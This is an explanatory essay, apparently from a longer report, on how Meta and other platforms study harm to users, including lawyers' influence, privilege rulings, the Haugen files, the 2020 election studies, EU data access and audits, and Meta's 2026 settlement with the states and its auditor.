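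The objection is serious because participants know whether they have left Facebook, but it also applies to published studies. In 2020, economists led by Hunt Allcott reported that people paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier. Meta itself took part in a larger study of the same kind as Mercury, a joint project with academics around the 2020 election. Some users left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and in 2025 the team reported small improvements in their mood.

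Even a failed pilot is a result, though, and Meta could have published it with the caveat about expectations so that others could build on the design. It could also have tested its explanation by checking whether people who thought well of Facebook felt better too. Whether its answer to Congress was misleading depends mostly on how far Mercury could be trusted. The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) noted that the underlying documents were not public at the time and that Meta objected to how many of them the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. The first accounts therefore relied on passages that one side had picked.

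Some proposed studies never take place. Staff once proposed an audit of Facebook features that might be addictive, according to Egypt Independent. They thought it could improve users' wellbeing and help "preempt any regulations", but they also asked teams to consider a possible loss of engagement. The company did not carry out the audit. A spokeswoman said that its researchers had continued to study users' negative experiences to improve the platforms.

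### Who inside the company sees the findings

In July 2023 Instagram's wellbeing team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and for its head of product. The team had found that teenagers came across content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times. Company lawyers cut these figures from the slides and changed a line about teenagers and parents being "worried" about social media to one about their "caring deeply".

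The team's chat about the edits became public in a federal trial in Oakland, California, which MLex (2026) covered. One member guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She then passed on an in-house lawyer's instruction to get the slides "buttoned up" so they would not create litigation risk for Mosseri. Mosseri told the court, "This is all news to me." He said he had never encouraged people to bring him less information, and that legal review existed to give executives the best information possible.

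Francesco Fogu, the design director who took part in the chat, testified that when something disappeared from the start of the slides, the team made sure it came up later. He also said the meeting led to Teen Accounts, a set of protections Instagram introduced in 2024. If he's right, the edits did little damage that time. They still gave the company's defense lawyers a say in what its head of product knew about the danger to teenagers. According to the states, nobody had published the figures before the trial.

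### Marking research as privileged

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court if the purpose was to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a dataset by emailing it to a lawyer. But the company can try to withhold its discussions with the lawyer about what the data mean and what to do about them. O'Connor thinks Meta's staff copied lawyers into sensitive conversations so that the company could withhold them.

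Judges have disagreed about Meta's privilege claims. In Washington, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that the four documents fell under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She noted that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research while Meta was already facing many related lawsuits. She found only probable cause, a low standard, and wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done wrong.

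In January 2026 two California courts considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court found no sign that Meta had destroyed anything, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' edits both existed. The state court in Los Angeles held that the privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The Chamber argued that lawyers routinely check drafts for careless wording, such as one employee's guess presented as the company's conclusion.

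Washington's highest court declined in July 2026 to set aside Williams's orders because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to that relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. During the Oakland trial in August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave the states access to the wellbeing team's chat, holding that the lawyers had been giving business advice, which attorney-client privilege does not cover. A judge later ordered Meta to review its privilege claims on 300 more documents after the plaintiffs' lawyers complained about hats that Instagram had embroidered with "a/c priv", as Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reported.

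The Los Angeles ruling matters most for other companies. It lets lawyers confidentially steer a company's future research away from possible harms, as long as the company keeps what it already has, and even strict judges can do little about studies that were never run.

### The Instagram research that Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The *Journal* began its series on the documents on September 13, 2021, and covered Instagram's effects on teenage girls the next day. An internal slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

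The slide overstated the evidence. Its figure came from surveys that asked teenagers whether they had recently struggled with various problems and, if so, whether Instagram made the problem better, worse or neither. About 32 percent of the girls with body image problems, not of all girls, answered "worse". The rest said that Instagram made no difference or helped. Facebook also pointed out that body image was the only one of the 12 problems in the survey for which more of the affected girls said Instagram had made things worse than said it had made them better.

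The surveys also asked teenagers to judge cause and effect. A girl who feels bad about her body can't know how she would feel if she had never opened Instagram. She may blame the app because she has heard others blame it, or fail to blame it because she no longer notices herself comparing her body with others there. Without a comparison group, such answers show what teenagers believe about Instagram but are weak evidence of what it does to them.

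The findings were still a good reason to run a better study. Meta had attempted one in 2020 with Project Mercury, though that study was flawed. Meta had still not published it in October 2021, when its head of global affairs denied in an interview that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet" because it disliked the implications.

Other companies have stopped research from being published. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name from it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

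### Influence on outside researchers

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that companies publish the favorable part of their research. They list papers from Meta that connect Facebook with longer life, comfort after a bereavement and higher voter turnout, and accept that each finding may be true. They know of no paper in which Facebook reported a failed measure against hate speech, although it must have tried some.

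The October 2026 documents also include plans for research that Meta would not run itself. According to O'Connor, staff discussed working with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, on a study of young people's mental health. They hoped to "get credit" for proposing it and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". In *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026), she adds that staff had another group in mind if that failed, and wanted to ensure the study left out evaluations of product features. The plan may never have been carried out. Meta used a National Academies report on social media as evidence when New Mexico sued it, but the quoted documents do not show that the company influenced that report.

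Meta staff also discussed Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the decline in young people's mental health. They set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" him, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. One executive hoped that "Gellman" would write a critical piece, apparently meaning the statistician Andrew Gelman. Gelman says nobody from Meta contacted him about Haidt. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has criticized Haidt's book, says Meta has never approached her to shape what she says on the subject. Heer (2026), in *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, found no direct reference to her in the unsealed notes.

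The plan seems to have hurt Meta's independent defenders more than it hurt Haidt. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, the researcher boyd (2026) complains that people now doubt the sincerity of scholars who knew nothing of the plan. Clear records of who takes company money would help. O'Connor, who co-wrote *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), reports that at least half of the prominent studies it examined had ties to technology companies that their authors should have disclosed, and that many did not disclose them. A tie doesn't make a study wrong, but readers need to know about it to take it into account.

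### Do lawsuits punish companies for looking?

Defenders of company secrecy can reasonably reply that a company that studies harm produces evidence its opponents can use, while one that never looks has none to hand over. In its August 2026 judgment against Meta, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court relied on the company's own slides. According to one slide, 18.3 percent of Instagram's teenage users in a given week showed signs of problematic use. According to another, 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who approach children for sex) in a 2019 test belonged to teenagers. Earlier in the case, a jury had set penalties of $375 million.

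The states' claims against Meta, which the company settled that month, also relied heavily on its internal research, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Horwitz noticed that the school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were mostly less detailed than those against Meta. Those companies may have done less harm, or they may only have written less down. In either case, a cautious lawyer at any of them would advise against commissioning a study like Project Mercury.

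The reply helps explain companies' behavior but is weaker as a justification for it. The New Mexico jury had to count the young people who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The penalty therefore depended on what Meta failed to disclose, and publishing the research would have reduced that penalty. Publishing is a limited defense, because a state can also sue over the harm itself, as New Mexico did in the second half of its case. Avoiding research also carries legal risk, because courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed, although it is hard to prove what an unrun study would have found.

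OpenAI's behavior suggests that companies choose whether to publish unfavorable findings about their users. With MIT, it published the finding that heavier chatbot users ended a month lonelier. In October 2025, two months after a teenager's parents sued it over his suicide, it published an estimate that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It may have felt safer publishing the estimate because plaintiffs had not yet used such figures against it at trial.

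### What changed after 2021

Meta doesn't publish its budget for studying harm, so nobody outside the company knows whether it spent less after Haugen's disclosures, but it did change how it handled such work. In October 2021 it closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most employees. Weeks later it adopted new rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, and the documents that reached Congress in 2025 describe advice to involve lawyers so that the privilege would apply. When the lawyers edited the Instagram slides in 2023, a member of the team wrote that it was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the *Journal*'s series of that name.

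George Volichenko, who worked on safety tools for teenagers, testified that he left Meta in 2023 after concluding that his team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits, according to MLex (2026). In August 2026 a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because the leak had shown him how others would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. He was right about the slide on teenage girls, which many people took to describe a third of all teenage girls. Publishing the whole survey at the time would have been the best way to prevent that misreading.

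Publication continued, and *Science* and *Nature* printed the first results of the 2020 election studies in 2023. But the research on teenagers' wellbeing that Meta's critics most wanted still came out mainly through courts and Congress. The leak and the lawsuits came within about a year of each other, so it's hard to separate their effects.

### Registration, reporting and protection for staff

Medicine responded to companies hiding trial results by requiring them to register trials before they start. Platforms could likewise register any study of mood, health or minors, stating its question, main measure, size and planned end date. The register would then have listed Mercury as a pilot that the company stopped, with a reason that others could have questioned. Routine tests, such as those of button colors, could be exempt. Registration requires no one's approval, so it would be hard to argue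 that it deters testing as much as prior review might.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that registration is enough. A company can try several designs privately and register the one that worked, and researchers can depart from a registered plan. One of the election papers disclosed about three dozen departures. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, which made the feed cleaner than usual. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require approval from an independent institutional review board for all technology research on people. The boards' records could then show what share of approved studies were never published.

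A duty to report would cover what a register misses. Makers of consumer products must tell the US government promptly when they learn of a defect that could seriously injure people. If platforms had a similar duty, Meta would have had to report the rates at which teenagers saw self-harm content. But a reporting duty alone would give companies even more reason not to look for harm, so it would have to come with a duty to study certain risks, at least for services with many young users.

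Lawmakers could also reduce the incentive that lawsuits give companies to avoid safety research or hide its results. American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because otherwise people would hesitate to make repairs. Congress could similarly protect safety studies that a company registered in advance and published in full. Injured users would lose some of their best evidence, so the protection should at least lapse when a company hides a result or fails to act on it.

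All of these rules depend on someone inside noticing when the company breaks them. Researchers usually sign agreements that forbid them to talk about their work. Haugen could rely on legal protection for people who report securities violations to the SEC, but a researcher who thinks a feature hurts teenagers may have no such claim. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, sued Meta in June 2026 over a private arbitration order that bars her from talking about the company or promoting her memoir (Ortutay, 2026, *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*). Meta has called the book's accusations false. A 2025 California law protects staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but a study of lonely chatbot users would hardly qualify. A useful law would let researchers take findings about users' safety to a regulator regardless of any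 agreement they had signed, while leaving companies free to protect source code and unreleased products.

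## Checking the company from outside

Even good whistleblower protection works only if someone inside a company notices a problem and is willing to report it. Outsiders can investigate for themselves by running a study jointly with the company, by obtaining its data or experimenting on its users without its help, or by auditing it under a law or court order.

| Outside check | What it can see | When it acts | Whom it answers to |
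|---|---|---|---|
| Joint study | What the company agrees to measure | During that study, with no view of the company's other tests | Universities and journals, within terms the company accepted |
| Data access and independent experiments | Records the company has to release, or how volunteers respond to the researchers' own changes | Usually months after the company's test | The regulator that approves the request, or a university's review board |
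| Auditor | Internal records, systems and staff | Once a year or less often | A regulator or attorneys general, though the company pays |

None of the three routinely reviews a company's plan before the experiment starts. That kind of review would require something closer to an outside board with the power to approve studies.

### The 2020 election project

In August 2020 Facebook, now Meta, announced a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and picked 15 colleagues. The terms were unusually favorable to the academics. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and registered their hypotheses before they saw any results. Meta could not block a paper over its findings. But the academics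 depended on Meta's staff to build the experiments and handle the raw data.

The participants were adults who had agreed to take part. The company announced that some might see more or fewer posts of certain kinds, and that others might have to stay off the platforms for a time. A similar general notice would suit many platform tests.

Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for about three months, starting in late September 2020. One replaced Meta's ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, and the last reduced the posts Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. In a fourth experiment, roughly 35,000 people agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram. Some stayed away for the six weeks before the election. The control group stayed away for only the first of those weeks, so both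 groups consisted of people willing to leave.

*Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. The three feed changes had large effects on what people saw and did, but none measurably altered political attitudes such as hostility toward the other party. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. People without reshared posts saw less political news and knew less about current events.

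Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that key features of the platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization. The experiments support a narrower conclusion because they lasted only three months, took place during an election in which most people had already made up their minds, and changed the feeds of long-time users while leaving everyone else's unchanged. Ten years of algorithmic ranking could have changed American politics without any of these experiments detecting it.

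### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as the project's observer and published his assessment alongside the papers. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that it should not be a model for later collaborations. He described the academics as having "independence by permission", because Meta had chosen to grant it.

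Wagner's reasons have more to do with what the academics knew than with interference by Meta. Meta's employees understood how the company's data and code fitted together, and the academics did not. The academics could reject a bad analysis, but they had little way of knowing about a better measure or analysis that Meta's staff had not mentioned. They also could not make the company repeat the project, and Meta does not seem to have set up a comparable one for the 2024 election.

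For example, in a September 2024 letter to *Science*, a group that included Przemyslaw Grabowicz of the University of Massachusetts Amherst pointed to Meta's 63 emergency measures against harmful content. Using other data from Facebook, they estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources had fallen by about 24 percent. The control group in the chronological-feed experiment was using this cleaner feed, and readers could easily think the paper described the normal one.

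If the emergency changes removed 24 percent of untrustworthy content, a normal feed would have contained about a third more of it than the control group saw. Facebook's chronological feed raised exposure to such content by about two-thirds compared with the control group, but the increase over a normal feed would have been only about a quarter. This rough calculation assumes that the emergency changes had no effect on the chronological feed, which is doubtful. The chronological feed probably did raise exposure compared with a normal feed, but probably not by two-thirds.

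The academics replied that the letter did not show their results to be wrong, and the journal did not retract the paper. Both sides have a point. The paper accurately reported what happened in those months, but Meta controlled the baseline. Even a well-run joint study compares its treatment with whatever the company is doing to everyone else at the time, and the company can change that in the middle of the study.

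### Europe's right to data

The European Union has tried to give outside researchers a right to platforms' data, so that they don't have to depend on the companies' permission. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. A chatbot has these duties only if the Commission designates it too.

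Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get platform data. Article 40(12) requires platforms to give qualified researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain data the company does not publish. According to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on coordinated political messaging, the public-data route has been in force since 2023, and the Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access in July 2025 and opened its request portal that October.

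To make a vetted request, a researcher must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, and explain which risk to people in the EU the work addresses and why it needs the data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) adds that applicants disclose their funding, possible conflicts of interest and plans for handling the data. The regulator in the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for most of the large American platforms, then decides whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

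The Commission's detailed rules list the results of A/B tests of new features among the examples of data that researchers may request through this procedure. This goes further than anything in US law. If TikTok ran a test in Europe like the one in the United States, where it withheld a safeguard from some users, a European researcher could in principle request the results. Results from a test confined to American users would be much harder to obtain, because a request has to serve the study of risks in the EU.

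The regulator has 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application, and many A/B tests last one or two weeks, so researchers get results from those tests only after they have ended. *Research Opportunities and Challenges* expected the first decisions in late February 2026 and predicted that the early ones would be slow because researchers, regulators and platforms were not used to each other's terms. It is unclear how many requests regulators have approved since then.

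Applicants also have to know what to ask for. The law requires requests to be necessary and proportionate, but *Puppets or partners?* cites work by Botero Arcila and colleagues, who argue that researchers without broad access may be unable to specify the data they need. Platforms must now publish inventories of their data, which should help. But the rules do not settle which categories of data a platform must make available, and a holdout group that appears in no inventory would be as hidden in Europe as TikTok's was in the United States.

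The older route to public data sets a poor precedent. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) found that each platform had developed its own procedures and criteria. Most require a formal application, and many also require researchers to accept long contracts. Platforms have refused requests, arguing that the research did not exclusively serve the study of systemic risks in the EU. The data researchers receive can differ from what ordinary users see. *Puppets or partners?* cites an evaluation by Santini and colleagues, which found that platforms delay some requests and refuse others.

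Companies sometimes have legitimate privacy reasons for limiting researchers' access to data. Even public posts can contain a good deal of personal information, and Facebook learned the risks of sharing user data in 2018, when it emerged that an academic's app had collected data on millions of its users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulation online, notes that privacy law also slows research by requiring researchers to justify why their processing of data is in the public interest.

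The Commission has begun to enforce the access rules. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access and partly for its misleading blue checkmarks and poor archive of advertisements. The fine was small next to the maximum of 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and the access violation concerned public data. Enforcement will be harder when a platform refuses to hand over its own experiments.

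### The American bill

The closest US counterpart is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill that grew out of a proposal by the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware and several colleagues announced it in 2021 and have introduced it more than once since. Researchers would submit projects to the National Science Foundation, and platforms would have to supply data for approved projects under privacy safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement. The bill would also protect researchers from lawsuits when they collect public data responsibly.

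Congress has not passed it, so American researchers depend on whatever access a company offers, which can change quickly. Twitter ended free access to its research data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow popular posts, in August 2024. According to *Beyond Disinformation*, X now gives free research access only where the DSA requires it and charges everyone else.

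Even if it became law, the bill would mainly let people outside the company study what has already happened. Under the bill, as under the European procedure, a researcher could ask for the results of an experiment but could not require the company to run one, run it longer or leave children out.

### Experiments without the company's help

Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the feed themselves. In November 2025 *Science* published an experiment on X that did not involve the company. Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues recruited 1,256 volunteers, who installed a browser extension. When a volunteer opened X, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which scored them for hostility toward political opponents and for antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved high-scoring posts up or down the feed before the volunteer saw them.

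After ten days, people who had seen less of this content felt warmer toward the other party, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who had seen more felt colder. The researchers compared the change to about three years of ordinary drift in American opinion. Jeffrey Hancock, a co-author of the Facebook emotion study, was also on this team, but this time the participants knew about the research and had agreed to it.

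The result is hard to compare with the 2020 project, which found no effect on attitudes. Piccardi's team targeted the most hostile posts, while the 2020 experiments changed broad features of the feed. The team's experiment also lasted ten days, a short time to show that an effect lasts. But as outsiders, the team could choose an intervention that Meta might not have proposed.

Browser extensions work on computers, but most people use social media on phones. Open networks give outside researchers another option. *Beyond Disinformation* contrasts TikTok, where researchers must apply for access, with Bluesky, a network similar to X that provides its data through an open interface. Bluesky also lets anyone build a feed that other users can subscribe to in the app. When a subscriber opens the feed, Bluesky's servers request a list of posts from the builder's server and send it the subscriber's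 account identifier. A research team that runs the server can randomly assign accounts to two ranking rules and compare what people do, without Bluesky's agreement.

This makes it possible to run a proper A/B test entirely in public, with a published ranking rule and a plan that others can criticize. On the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculation, the smallest change in use that a feed with 10,000 subscribers could detect is about 6 percent, whereas a large platform can measure changes of 1 percent or less. Bluesky's users also chose to leave larger networks, or never liked them, so their reactions may be a poor guide to those of teenagers on Instagram. An experiment on a researcher's own feed is useful for showing what a ranking rule can do, but it cannot show what TikTok's rule did to anybody.

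Companies can also shut such work down. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed an extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but the agency publicly said it did not.

Outside experimenters also need oversight. The University of Zurich team that posted AI-written comments on Reddit was independent of the platform, yet it treated its subjects worse than many company tests do. People who subscribe to a researcher's feed have agreed to see it, but they have not quite agreed to a comparison of two versions. University review boards in the United States would normally review such a study before it begins, so in this respect it gets more advance scrutiny than a company's experiment.

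### Yearly audits in Europe

Unlike researchers, who choose what to study, auditors must check a list of duties whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Under the DSA, very large platforms must assess at least once a year how their services, including their ranking systems, contribute to risks such as harm to minors or to users' mental health, and take steps to reduce those risks. An independent firm must audit the company's compliance every year, at the company's expense.

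The Act limits the ties between an audit firm and the platform it audits. The firm may not have sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not be paid according to the result. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall result is not positive, the platform has a month to say how it will respond to the recommendations. The platform sends the reports to the regulators and publishes them with confidential material removed. Platforms published the first set in November 2024. EY audited Meta and Google, and KPMG audited TikTok.

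The company still picks the auditor, as it picks a commercial review board, and a firm that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. An annual audit is also a poor way to find one harmful experiment among tens of thousands. The auditor could usefully ask how the company approves its tests and check a sample, but a two-week test can end 50 weeks before the auditor arrives.

The Act does require a platform to carry out a risk assessment before it releases a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks the Act lists. In spring 2024 TikTok introduced TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded users with points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened proceedings on April 22 because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, particularly that of addictive use by children, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself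 within days, and in August it made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU.

The Commission's intervention on TikTok Lite may be the fastest by any outside body to stop a platform from trying something on its users, but it still came after the launch. The company makes the assessment itself, and nobody has to approve it. It also helped that TikTok Lite was public. The Commission would have had much more trouble finding an unannounced change that reached one user in a hundred.

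### Meta's settlement with the states

The most detailed outside check on user experiments so far comes from an American lawsuit. On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta settled with attorneys general from most of the states. They had accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to hook young people, misleading the public about the dangers and collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied wrongdoing. It will pay the states up to about $17 billion, or about $18 billion including a separate agreement with Texas, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

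The deal was a consent judgment, a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so the judge handles any breach. The states and Meta told the court in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that lawyers and technical experts had negotiated for more than two years. The judge approved the settlement within a day.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists what changes for users under 18 in the participating states. By default, they get two hours a day across both apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., except for direct messages. Only a parent can lift either limit. Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers can choose a non-personalized feed, and they no longer see like counts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with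 Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content.

Section II.F.2 of the settlement allows Meta to run "reasonable, limited duration tests" of safety features, and the auditor may judge whether those tests are reasonable. Without such an exception, Meta arguably could not run a holdout at all, because every teenager in the control group would lack a protection that the court had ordered. Under the clause, however, Meta cannot, at least in principle, keep a control group on the old version for as long as the product team finds it useful.

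The quoted words do not specify a number of users or weeks. Withholding the 15-minute prompts from 1 percent of teenagers for six weeks looks reasonable, since nobody knows whether the prompts work, but withholding the block on overnight use from 10 percent for six months does not. Many cases between those two are debatable, and the auditor's first few decisions will probably matter more than the text. It would help if the auditor told Meta early what it expects, such as a sample size calculated from the safety question, a stopping rule and a reason for including the youngest users.

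According to the California Attorney General, the settlement also includes an injunction against false, misleading or deceptive statements by Meta about safety features. A fake safety control like the one New York accuses TikTok of testing would probably violate the injunction.

Section II.F.3 requires Meta to carry out internal research on teenagers. This is a change from the past few years, when a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a company to know as little as possible. In its summary, Meta mentions regularly evaluating how often teenagers come across potentially harmful experiences. The section does not specify who designs the research, and a company can meet a research requirement with a study that is too short or too small to find anything.

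### The auditor

Section III sets up the audit. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that a bipartisan committee of at most six attorneys general's offices chooses the auditor together with Meta. Each side can therefore block a candidate. Meta pays the auditor, but unlike a client of a commercial review board, it cannot simply hire a friendlier one.

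The auditor has access to Meta's staff and systems, raw and aggregated data, and internal documents and messages. Vetted researchers in Europe must name the data they want in advance, but this auditor can read the discussion in which a team decided what to measure and then question the team. The settlement protects employees who talk to the auditor, so a Meta researcher who thinks a test is harming teenagers can now report it to the auditor.

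Privileged material is the main exception to the auditor's access. This matters at Meta, where former staff and several judges have described lawyers taking part in decisions about research on young users. If a lawyer advised a team to drop a question from a study, the auditor might see the finished study and never learn about the question. The auditor could notice that something was missing and ask the team why, but could not demand to see the lawyer's advice.

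If Meta runs an unreasonable test, the auditor first has to find out about it from the records or from an employee. The auditor can then take its concerns directly to the states' committee. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor's recommendations do not bind Meta, but if the auditor identifies a "material weakness", Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it. If the states are still unhappy, they can go back to court, because the courts that enter the judgments keep the power to enforce them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). This process could easily take months. A test of limited duration would normally be over by then, so any correction would benefit teenagers in later tests.

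Most of the terms last ten years, though CyberInsider reports that the daily limit and the overnight block initially last five. The auditor writes five reports over the full term, an average of less than one a year. The reports are confidential, but the public gets summaries.

An earlier settlement gives some reason for caution. Facebook's 2012 order with the Federal Trade Commission also required regular assessments by an outside firm. PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls and found them effective for the two years up to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Assessors at the time relied heavily on what the company told them. The new auditor has the raw data and can interview staff, which should make a similar failure less likely, provided it has people who can navigate Meta's systems. Wagner's academics found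 that difficult despite their talent and good will.

No auditor seems to be in place yet. According to PPC Land, the court entered the judgment on August 26 and the agreement took effect on August 27. That gave Meta and the states 60 days, until October 26, to choose an auditor. Neither side appears to have announced a name by early December, although the protections for teenagers are due within months. The auditor will be able to review any test Meta runs in the meantime only afterward.

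### What critics and defenders say

Supporters of the deal emphasize the auditor more than the money. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, promised "real transparency" and enforceable protections. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reported that Meta whistleblowers and others consider the auditor a key element, though nobody thinks the provision is perfect. New Mexico, which took its own case to judgment this year, could not get comparable terms from Meta. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, still considers the multistate deal weaker than what his state obtained, according to Fortune (2026).

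For research, the most important objection is secrecy. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit whose members have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that an independent check on Meta's statements is important. But he thinks the public is unlikely to see the data, so parents won't be able to judge for themselves how safe the platform is. He is probably right. Some confidentiality is sensible, since predators could learn from a full report how Meta detects them. But the public summaries could include the number of teenagers in a control group and the length of a test without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

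Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta and testified at the trial, wants obligations to be tied to results. He argues that someone independent should measure how much harm young people experience, because "the level of harm … cannot be what Meta says it is". Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that Meta had one of the most sophisticated systems in the world for detecting fake accounts but "no goals, no metrics" for checking users it suspected of being under 13.

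The settlement partly answers him. An auditor can check its accuracy thresholds for telling children, teenagers and adults apart, and its six-hour rule for reports. But the public descriptions include no maximum for how often teenagers may see content about self-harm, or for how many of them may receive sexual messages from strangers. An auditor who finds that the prompts appear on schedule will have to report compliance even if teenagers dismiss every one. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, expects the auditor to ensure that the protections are "actually effective", which the job description may not allow. Fairplay is skeptical that nudging people to take breaks will work, and would have preferred recommendation algorithms to be off by default.

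Other critics think the states bargained over the wrong things. Jennifer King of Stanford University notes that the settlement leaves infinite scroll alone, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which brings cases against technology companies, says that it relies too much on parents. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, replies that settlements are compromises and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with them. That is fair, and a verdict might not have produced an auditor. King also thinks the deal is a warning to AI developers about how they treat young users. But it does not bind them, so an attorney general who wanted an auditor for a chatbot company would have to win or settle another case.

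### A foundation for research

Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* reports that the settlement also provides for a research foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. CyberInsider describes the foundation as independent and says Meta will supply data from users who agree to share it for this purpose.

Relying on consent is right in principle, especially for teenagers, but like any opt-in it skews the sample. For example, a teenager who hides an account from their parents is unlikely to sign up. The foundation would need to know at least how its volunteers compare with other users in age and time spent on the platform, and only Meta can provide that information.

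Much will also depend on whether the foundation can learn which posts teenagers saw. Meta is withholding that information from the outside labs in its project with the Center for Open Science.

The foundation would be most useful if it studied the settlement's own safeguards. Nobody knows whether a two-hour limit improves teenagers' sleep or mood, or whether they move to another app, as Meta predicts. Comparing teenagers whose parents lift the limit with those whose parents keep it would be misleading, because those families differ in other ways. A randomized test would give a much better answer, and Section II.F.2 seems to allow one. If the foundation designed it, using volunteers and a university's review board, the test would be a rare experiment on a platform's users that someone outside the company had examined beforehand.

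## Designing an independent review board for platforms

A foundation that tests Meta's safeguards on volunteers would see only a tiny share of the company's experiments and none of any other platform's. Since 2013, several people have proposed a standing board to review companies' plans in advance, but none of the proposals has become law. They differ on which tests the board should review, whether its members may work for the company, and what a refusal would stop.

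### Committees of employees

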